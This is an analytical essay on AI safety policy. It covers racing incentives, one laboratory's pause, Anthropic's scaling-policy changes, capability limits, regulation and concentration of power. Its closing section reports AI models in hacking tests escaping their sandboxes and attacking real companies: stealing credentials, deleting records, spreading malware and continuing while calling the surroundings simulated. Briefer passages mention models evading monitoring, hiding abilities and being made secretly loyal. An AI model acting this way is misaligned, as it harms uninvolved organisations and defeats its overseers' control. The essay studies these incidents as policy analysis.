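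The clearest of the other patterns was that players copied their rivals. If the rival had just made an unsafe choice, the odds that a player would do the same were about 1.8 times as high, other things being equal. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis the effect was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. It also applied only when both players had just chosen safe development. If the player's own last choice was unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

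The experiment suggests that developers who already think AI is very dangerous may not slow down when they hear that it is even more dangerous. It doesn't show that warnings are useless. The larger difference in unsafe choices was between the 10% group and the other two, so persuading someone that a small risk is large might still work. The players also knew the exact odds, and a setback hurt only the person who took the risk. An AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, which gives outsiders a reason to intervene. The players had no government that could change the rules, whereas many warnings about AI are meant to persuade governments to do that.

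If players copy safe choices as well as unsafe ones, one developer's restraint might spread. The experiment offers some support for this, since players were more likely to switch to safe development after a rival had chosen it. But these are correlations from a game in which restraint set a player back only half a step, whereas a pause could put an AI company out of business.

### One laboratory's restraint and a common rule

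In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan estimates how much one laboratory could achieve alone. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all, but a laboratory that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

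In the main scenario, three racing laboratories each spend half their computing power on capability research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their combined payoff, they would take 69 months and the probability would be 6%. The rule is close to a ban, since it would cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power.

The gap arises because a month's delay looks much more expensive to one laboratory than to all three together. Let H be the total hazard over the period, so that the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Together, the laboratories would accept another month's delay if it lowered H by 0.0025, which is the monthly discount rate r. A laboratory in a race accepts the delay only if it lowers H by at least

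N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of laboratories, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With three laboratories, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 0.083, or 33 times as much. The first term is 0.0075, three times the discount rate, because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates. The other 0.075 comes from the fear of losing the prize.

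If one laboratory adopts the common rule's pace alone, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they use for capability research only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule would achieve. Most of this drop comes from the laboratory's own restraint. If its rivals had not slowed at all, they would still have produced two thirds of the original hazard, which alone implies a 60% probability of catastrophe.

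One-sided restraint therefore helps little in this scenario, but it doesn't backfire. It might do worse in other scenarios, because rivals speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is small compared with what they would earn anyway. The three laboratories in the model are also equally dangerous, so it can't be used to test the common claim that a careful laboratory makes the world safer by staying ahead.

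A delay can increase the danger even if everyone joins in, because each month gives safety researchers more time to learn but also prolongs exposure to AI systems that are already dangerous. In the main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the later hazard by almost two thirds, and a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If researchers learned nothing during that pause, the probability would be about 76%. If they learned nothing during a year's pause halfway to the final capability level, when the systems are more dangerous, it would be about 87%.

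All these numbers depend on assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% and the 40% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then set κ to produce that result. So the model shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, not how strong it is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

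### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord asks companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee it all. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

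The accord also sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much as before by going faster. It could still reduce risk if the audits led companies to do more safety work. If every laboratory raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, the laboratories would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, a case of risk compensation, but the probability of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4%.

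The model doesn't cover how well the audits would work. Under the accord, companies are supposed to make sure that their AI models don't hack into outside systems, and a good auditor might prevent some incidents whatever the pace of development. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These meetings might eventually help them agree on speed, although competition law could limit what they can discuss.

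Amodei, who signed the accord for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### Whether a pause would backfire

The usual objection to a one-sided pause is that less careful rivals would take the lead. In an invented example, one developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and its rival has a 30% chance. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 20%. Suppose the careful developer pauses to improve safety, which cuts its own risk to 5% but also cuts its chance of winning to 20%. The pause backfires, raising the overall risk to 25% (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30%).

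In this example, the pause instead reduces overall risk if it leads the rival to take more care and cut its own risk from 30% to below about 24%. The pause also helps if the two developers were equally dangerous to begin with, since it then doesn't matter which wins. The objection therefore works only if the developer that pauses really is safer than its rivals and its example has little influence on them. Developers tend to believe they are safer than their rivals, as the founders of several AI laboratories did.

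A pause might also create an overhang, the same problem Christiano feared from avoiding RLHF. Companies would keep buying chips and then use them all when the pause ended. Gan's model, which can be used to estimate the size of this effect, assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of computing power. After a twelve-month pause at the start, a laboratory would have four times as many chips and progress twice as fast. It would then need about 11 months to finish instead of 18, so the year's pause would delay the end by only about five months.

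On these assumptions, overhang cancels more than half the delay but doesn't make the pause harmful. Safety researchers still have five extra months by the end, and more than that before the earlier systems arrive. Overhang could make a pause backfire if rapid progress is itself dangerous because it leaves people less time to notice a problem before the next system appears. Gan's model leaves this out, since the danger of each advance depends on its size, not its speed. Governments could reduce the overhang by limiting chips as well as research, and companies might buy fewer chips anyway if they couldn't use them.

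If only one country imposes a pause, developers may relocate to another. How many would move depends on whether they could take their chips and staff and still sell to customers in the country they left. A country that restricts training but lets companies sell models trained abroad gives developers a strong reason to leave. A country with a large market could make leaving much less attractive by applying its rules to every model sold there. Moving takes time, so a pause may still delay development somewhat even if some developers leave. The worst result would be a short pause that permanently moved development to a country with weaker supervision.

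An international pause would largely avoid driving AI development to other countries or letting less careful rivals get ahead, but it would not avoid overhang. It would be much harder to agree on and verify, and enforcing it might require a dangerous concentration of power.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the best-known promise of one-sided restraint. It set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, required stricter safeguards for models that crossed them, and committed Anthropic to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. The company dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026.

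Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high, and by the time researchers finished longer laboratory studies, more powerful models were available. Anthropic therefore had a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act. Governments had meanwhile become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the stricter safeguards also seemed impossible for one company to achieve. For example, the research organisation RAND had said that its highest standard for protecting models from theft was "currently not possible".

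Anthropic also argued that a lone pause could make the world less safe because, if others kept going, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). One executive said such commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

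The pledge was never as firm as many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

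The new policy kept the existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a public list of nonbinding safety goals. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word. Some concluded that no company's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, because they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They eventually decided that it was better for Anthropic to be honest than to leave a promise in its policy that it wouldn't follow in practice. But they argued that if Anthropic believes one company can't solve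 the problem, it should push harder for regulation.

Anthropic's experience gives mixed evidence on whether restraint spreads. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that eventually did so. This is a success, but writing a policy demands far less of a company than stopping work. Anthropic also says the policy led it to build better safeguards, so the pledge did some good even though it never caused a pause.

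An actual pause might have done more, because it would have credibly signalled that a leading company thought the danger was serious, and might have persuaded governments to impose limits on everyone. Neither the invented example of two developers nor Gan's model includes this possibility. A pause would have been an expensive gamble for Anthropic, which is one reason to be wary of its judgement that pausing would make the world less safe.

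The new policy can change easily too. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July. But a company can hold back without a pledge, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they slowed some of their training after incidents in 2026.

### Limiting capability by perplexity

Later in 2026, leaders of both companies called for restraint that would apply to all the main developers. Amodei's legislative proposals included a speed limit to prevent AI from building its own successors without human control, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter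 than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

Any such agreement needs something to measure. A rule like the one in Gan's model would limit the computing power that companies spend on capability research, but companies could relabel that research as something else. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest a definition that would be hard to evade. It counts doubtful cases as capability research, because wrongly restricting harmless work does less damage than leaving a loophole. They still exempt some safety work so that companies can use their remaining computing power to make AI safer.

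OpenAI's leaders preferred to limit the models themselves using perplexity, a measure suggested by their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely continuations. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this number, called the loss, and a lower loss is better. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* that Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models. Pachocki wrote that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to emerge below 0.8.

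Under Pachocki's proposal, each laboratory would promise not to cross a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. One advantage of loss as a measure is that researchers can calculate it after pretraining, the first stage of training, and use it to forecast how strong the finished model will be. Loss has also remained useful while many benchmarks have become too easy within months.

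Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and offered to work on shared measures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The table gives some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, as reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The second column is the loss, and the third is a score on an index of general capability, where higher is better.

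| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used much more reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3. Both scored far higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and o3 also beat GPT-4.5, which had a clearly lower loss. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet likewise had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

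Laboratories could also change their loss by adjusting the training or the format of the test. Each laboratory calculates its loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two laboratories' losses are falling but can't tell which laboratory is ahead. This makes a common limit harder to set, but it also means that publishing the losses probably does little to start the kind of close race that Armstrong and colleagues feared.

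Kaplan's most serious objection is that the limit could backfire. A laboratory that reached it could keep making its models more capable with more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous than pretraining. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting results, so it can also reward cheating or other unintended behaviour. The laboratory would then have a model that complied with the limit but was very capable and harder to trust.

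This is a strong objection to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had also proposed using other measurements. Kaplan wants to track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measurements would capture the effects of reinforcement learning, but they are harder to make than measurements of loss. A model that is good at evading monitoring might hide that ability when tested.

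## Regulation and the concentration of power

Someone must have the power to enforce a limit that binds every AI developer. A regulator strong enough to stop a reckless company could also protect a favoured one, and rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would leave fewer competitors. Regulation may therefore reduce the risk of losing control of AI while increasing the risk of concentrating power. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay about ways AI could go wrong, lists concentration of power as a catastrophe in its own right, in which a few people take control of the United States or another democracy.

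### Few developers or many

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington at the time, discussed this problem with 80,000 Hours in November 2025. She accepts that a few developers are easier to coordinate and regulate than many, but asks what happens next if the world avoids losing control of AI. She thinks small groups with so much power have historically been bad for everyone else.

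Toner doesn't want to spread AI as widely as possible either, because she takes the danger of losing control seriously. She wants people who favour concentration to explain how they would undo it afterwards and what evidence justifies it. Opinion may be moving toward her view. *The New AI Policy Frontier*, by Leicht, describes a gradual shift away from the old goal of a few centrally controlled, well-aligned systems.

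Karnofsky argued more broadly in his 80,000 Hours interview that almost any policy that affects AI pushes the world towards either centralisation or decentralisation, so its chance of doing harm approaches 50%. Even alignment research has this effect, because governments will choose different policies depending on how hard the problem looks.

This shows that nearly every policy has a downside, but not that policies are about as likely to do net harm as net good. A law that centralises power slightly and prevents many accidents will probably do more good than harm. The odds are close to even only if the two effects are similar in size, or if nobody can tell which is larger.

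### A worked trade-off

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law cuts the probability of losing control of AI by a fifth. It also adds two percentage points to the chance of entrenched misrule, meaning a bad government or ruling group that nobody can remove. Misrule is half as bad as losing control. If the starting probability of losing control is p per cent, the law's net benefit, in percentage points of loss-of-control risk, is

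0.2 × p − 0.5 × 2

and this is positive only if p is above 5%.

| Starting risk of losing control | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 1 | −0.98 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The top and bottom rows use the two ends of the range that Wiblin gave for well-informed people. As in the earlier example of merging AI projects, two people who start from opposite ends would vote differently even if they agreed about everything the law would do, so a better study of its effects wouldn't settle their argument.

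A legislator who trusts both of them equally must also decide how to combine their estimates. The simple average is about 25%, which is a strong reason to pass the law. But forecasters often use the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 3%, and at 3% the law does more harm than good.

The 5% threshold also depends on the other assumptions. It rises to 10% if misrule is as bad as losing control, which people disagree about. It falls to 2.5% if better drafting halves the added chance of misrule. The details of a law can therefore matter as much as whether it is passed.

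### Compliance costs and the evidence from GDPR

A rule that applies equally to every company can still drive out small competitors, because some of the costs of compliance are about the same for small and large companies. A safety team and an outside audit that together cost $5 million a year would take a quarter of the revenue of a company earning $20 million, but only 0.01% for a company earning $50 billion.

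Economists have studied this effect in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 25, 2018. The GDPR restricts what companies can do with EU residents' personal data, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites and recorded which suppliers each site contacted. They connected through a service that made them appear to be in France, where the law protected users.

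| Measure | One week after the law took effect | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Websites' use of all suppliers | −15% | Back to its earlier level |
| Use of advertising suppliers | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among all suppliers | +17% | Back to its earlier level |
| Concentration among advertising suppliers | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Websites were more likely to keep their large suppliers than their small ones, and suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained share. Three quarters of the initial drop in use came within two days of the deadline, so the law almost certainly caused it. The recovery is harder to explain, because the industry was growing anyway and regulators did not fine anyone in it until the end of 2020. Johnson and colleagues also had no clean control group, because the law applied so widely. Nobody knows whether strict enforcement would have made the concentration last.

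*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that market concentration rose and most suppliers lost market share. Even websites for audiences outside the EU, which the GDPR did not bind, reduced their connections to suppliers. But *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found little change in the distribution of tracking software in mobile apps, a market that already seemed highly concentrated.

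*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports the most dramatic result. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019, it concludes that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave and reduced the entry of new ones by 47.2%. The number of new apps that soon reached 10,000 installations fell by nearly as much, so consumers lost some apps they would have used.

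The exit figure is probably too high. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at the time, and more than half a million apps disappeared between late March and the end of April 2018, before the law took effect. In the model that Janßen and colleagues use, existing apps should leave when the law takes effect, not before. Apple's App Store, whose developers faced the same law, shrank by only about 3% between the second and third quarters of that year.

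Their survey of 650 German app developers is better evidence that GDPR drove out some apps. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had developed an app but decided not to launch it. Developers who had gone out of business could not answer, so these figures may be too low. But they don't come close to showing that a third of all apps left because of GDPR.

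The average cost of the law was modest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites studies which found that the law reduced technology companies' profits by 2.1% and that its limits on data raised firms' production costs by 0.1% to 0.6%. The finding that small firms bore most of the burden is more reliable. Some also struggled to understand what the law required. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, cites a study of 15 British start-ups whose attempts to comply were often misdirected.

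These findings only partly apply to AI. GDPR covers almost every business that handles personal data, whereas laws on the most advanced AI mostly cover a few very large companies. Training a leading model is also so expensive that compliance adds little to the cost of entering the market. The findings on how websites chose their suppliers are more relevant, because a hospital worried about legal liability may prefer a well-known AI provider with a long record of audits, even if the law exempts smaller providers.

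A company can dominate a market and still have to obey the law. In December 2020, for example, the French data regulator fined Google €100 million. The GDPR studies measure market share, which is only an early step towards the unchecked power that Toner fears.

### Size thresholds

Legislators can spare small firms much of the burden by exempting them. California's SB 53, the milder bill that Newsom signed in September 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the bill as a disclosure requirement for the largest AI companies. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced AI that cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the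 Frontier* (2026).

With such a threshold, a start-up pays little or nothing, and the law may even help it catch up with larger rivals. But a small company with a dangerous model also faces less supervision. This will matter more if developers find more efficient methods, since a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations one year may need far fewer later. Lowering the threshold would bring such models under supervision, but more small firms would then have to pay for compliance.

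A threshold can also give officials power over particular companies if the officials decide which companies exceed it. India's data protection law puts its heaviest duties on companies that the government designates as significant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers this the right structure, provided the government uses it for the largest data processors and not for other purposes. A fixed numerical threshold leaves less room for favouritism, but legislators have to update it as the technology changes.

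### Capture and the three federal bills

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Toner worries that strict requirements introduced with good intentions could protect the leading AI companies from new competitors.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's first major safety bill, and investors paid for a campaign against state laws. Their opposition is some evidence that they expected the rules to hurt them more than help them. It doesn't rule out regulatory capture, because companies that expect a law to pass anyway have a strong reason to shape it in their favor.

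Captured rules can also be too weak. In October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than a rival proposal and said it would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The leak allowed safety advocates to object, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic then said it would revise the draft.

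A month earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), had published a letter to the Senate from a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute. The coalition asked Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, to require independent audits, and not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that were in Congress by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

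| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could require |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, limits on how fast capabilities grow, and human oversight of AI development |

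Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version of FRONTIER. That version based developers' duties on their size, and one sponsor said it would focus on only a handful of companies. This makes it the least likely of the three to raise costs for small firms. But it had no binding standards, so it may also do the least to prevent a loss of control.

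MONITOR would create a licensing system, which is the classic setting for regulatory capture. The agency that grants the licences decides who may compete, and an established company has more lawyers and more contacts in the agency than a new one. But according to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, licensing under a published law, with rules that a company could invoke in court, might leave officials with less arbitrary power than they have now.

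SAFE relies less on what companies choose to reveal, because government evaluators would work inside them. It would also give one official, the Commerce Secretary, the power to block a release. Outside verifiers spread that influence more widely, but they have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, so this problem may arise before Congress passes a law.

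### Open models

Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, so its developer can't withdraw it after discovering a danger, and users can train away its safeguards. This is the main argument for restricting open models. The main argument against restricting them is that people would then depend on the few companies that control access to closed models.

Wiblin suggested to Karnofsky that open models might make it harder for anyone to seize power, because everyone else could use the same model to resist. Karnofsky mostly agreed, but pointed out that a head of state has an army and other resources that ordinary users lack. Other heads of state would have the model too, which he thought might be enough.

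Copies of a model are also of limited use without computing power. If a company has a thousand times as many chips as its nearest rival, it can run a thousand times as many copies of the same model. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, therefore rejects unconditional openness and calls for a research commons with enough resources to compete with private companies. California took a small step in this direction with SB 53, which also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster. Shared computing power would let universities test safety claims without asking a company's permission. Its operator could also refuse dangerous projects, which nobody can do once a model has been downloaded.

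### Restricted release and internal-only models

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure how much the model helped in practice with finding them.

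The restriction gave defenders a head start. Programme members also fixed software used by many people outside the programme, who benefited too. But a private company chose who got that head start. Konwinski, who takes the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, objects to a handful of companies deciding who can work with the most advanced AI.

Mythos is a mild example of this problem. On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A restriction of about two months has little effect on the balance of power, but one that lasted for years, while the company used the model to build better ones, could have a very large effect.

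In November 2026, Axios reported that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Both companies already had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests.

Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but does much less to prevent a loss of control. A model that writes a company's code and runs its experiments may have more opportunity to cause harm than one that answers questions from the public. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If loss of control is the main worry, an internal-only policy could increase both dangers by encouraging a company to use a model it considers too risky to sell.

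It would also give the company exclusive use of the best available researcher, engineer and strategist. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* argues that automating AI development would at least concentrate influence over the leading AI companies, though the people who start with this influence might not keep it.

Secrecy also makes a deliberate seizure of power easier. Karnofsky fears that an employee, a hacker or even a chief executive could train a model to be secretly loyal to them. If the model later ran much of the economy or the armed forces, that person would control what had looked like many independent workers. He suggests that companies record every change to a model during training and require a second person to approve it, with no exception for the chief executive.

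Under the SAFE bill, evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, whereas the MONITOR bill would require approval before release. A licence that companies need only for release could backfire by giving them a reason to use their most dangerous models only internally.

### Powers that later governments inherit

A government that can inspect every advanced model, halt its release and direct its development has a lot of power over AI developers. Officials could use that power to stop a disaster, but dishonest ones could also use it to punish companies that supported the opposition, or to demand a version of a model without safeguards against its use for surveillance.

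Karnofsky describes how a head of state might use AI to entrench his rule. Until now, rulers have needed soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom might refuse an order or expose a plot. AI could replace them and watch everyone at once. A ruler might even create digital copies of himself to keep governing after his death, so that the regime never weakened. A law against careless AI development might give a ruler control over the systems that make this possible, though the law would not itself cause any of it.

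SAFE shows how quickly such powers can change hands. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill early in 2027, those measures would begin in the second half of 2028, and a new president would inherit them in January 2029. Congress would have to vote without knowing who that president would be. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher argues for designing AI governance on the assumption that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant.

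### Concentration without regulation

Power could become concentrated even if governments left AI alone. The most obvious reason Toner gives to expect concentration is the cost of computing power. If building better AI takes more money, the richest companies and governments will build it. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up* describes how inequality alone could produce a permanent upper class with most of the wealth and political power.

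This changes the worked example, because the two percentage points are the difference between having the law and not having it. Suppose the chance of entrenched misrule is 6% without the law, because one company would pull far ahead and be accountable to nobody. If the law reduces this to 5%, it lowers the risks of both misrule and losing control, and is worth having even for someone who puts the risk of losing control at 0.1%. Whether regulation concentrates power therefore depends on what would happen without it, which the GDPR studies cannot show for AI.

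Taxes and competition law could disperse power directly, as Toner says, but they would not make AI safer. Other measures might help with both problems. Toner recommends more disclosure by AI companies, more technical expertise in government and more research into how AI systems work. Wiblin adds that tools for finding hidden goals in a model could expose both an AI that is scheming for its own ends and one that somebody has made secretly loyal.

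Outside audits also help with both if no single body controls them. Under the three federal bills, states could keep stronger laws, so they could still check developers if a federal agency were captured. Companies would then have to follow several sets of rules, which is hardest for small ones unless the states exempt them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

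The same principle can apply to governments. Congress could make emergency powers expire unless it renews them, let courts review each halting order quickly, and give judges and legislators access to AI systems as good as the president's. Developers could train models to refuse illegal orders from anyone, including officials, which Karnofsky considers a good starting point. He is more cautious about training models to report their users, because they would sometimes accuse innocent people.

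The main provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe restrict what developers may do with AI but not what the government may do. Adding limits on the government would make regulation attractive to more people, but not to everyone. In the worked example, someone who puts the risk of losing control at 0.1% would support the law only if its added chance of misrule fell from 2 percentage points to less than 0.04 percentage points.

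## Harm from safety tests, disclosures and warnings in training data

Safety work can also do harm without any competitor or government reacting to it. A test can damage computers outside the test, and a true warning can help attackers or start a panic. A language model may learn bad behaviour from texts that warn against it.

### Tests that reached real systems

To measure how well a model can hack, evaluators often give it a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it has to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve hidden information. They usually remove the safeguards that stop released models from hacking, because they want to know what the underlying model can do. The exercise is then safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

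On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents the review found. In August, Anthropic found a fourth in records its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Meta and Google had similar incidents.

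| Model | What it did outside the test |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and user data from a company and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real |
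| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Entered one company and reportedly changed its internal systems |
| Google's Gemini | Entered three companies, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |

An unnamed source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said that Meta's model changed the hacked company's systems. Meta said only that the model had exploited a weakness in a third-party service, as Shepparton News reported. Gemini retrieved no information, according to Kerns (2026) in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*.

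An outside testing firm, Irregular, was involved in every case in the table. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but someone had left it open by mistake. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular said it told the laboratories about the problem in late July. Google did not confirm its May incidents until September 18, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them.

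Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer evidence that the internet was real, and the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals of their own or tried to hide their actions. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

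The known damage is small compared with the catastrophes that such tests are meant to prevent. But it affected organisations that had not agreed to take part, and the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Six of the 141,006 runs in the first review caused this kind of harm, or about one in 23,500. Any single run therefore seemed very unlikely to cause harm, but evaluators repeat these exercises many thousands of times.

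Anthropic could have learned much of this without harming anyone. Before the incidents, it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted area. When it later built simulated versions, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The real incidents are better evidence than simulations of how a model behaves when its mistakes have real victims. They also showed that Anthropic's pre-release tests had missed misalignment this severe.

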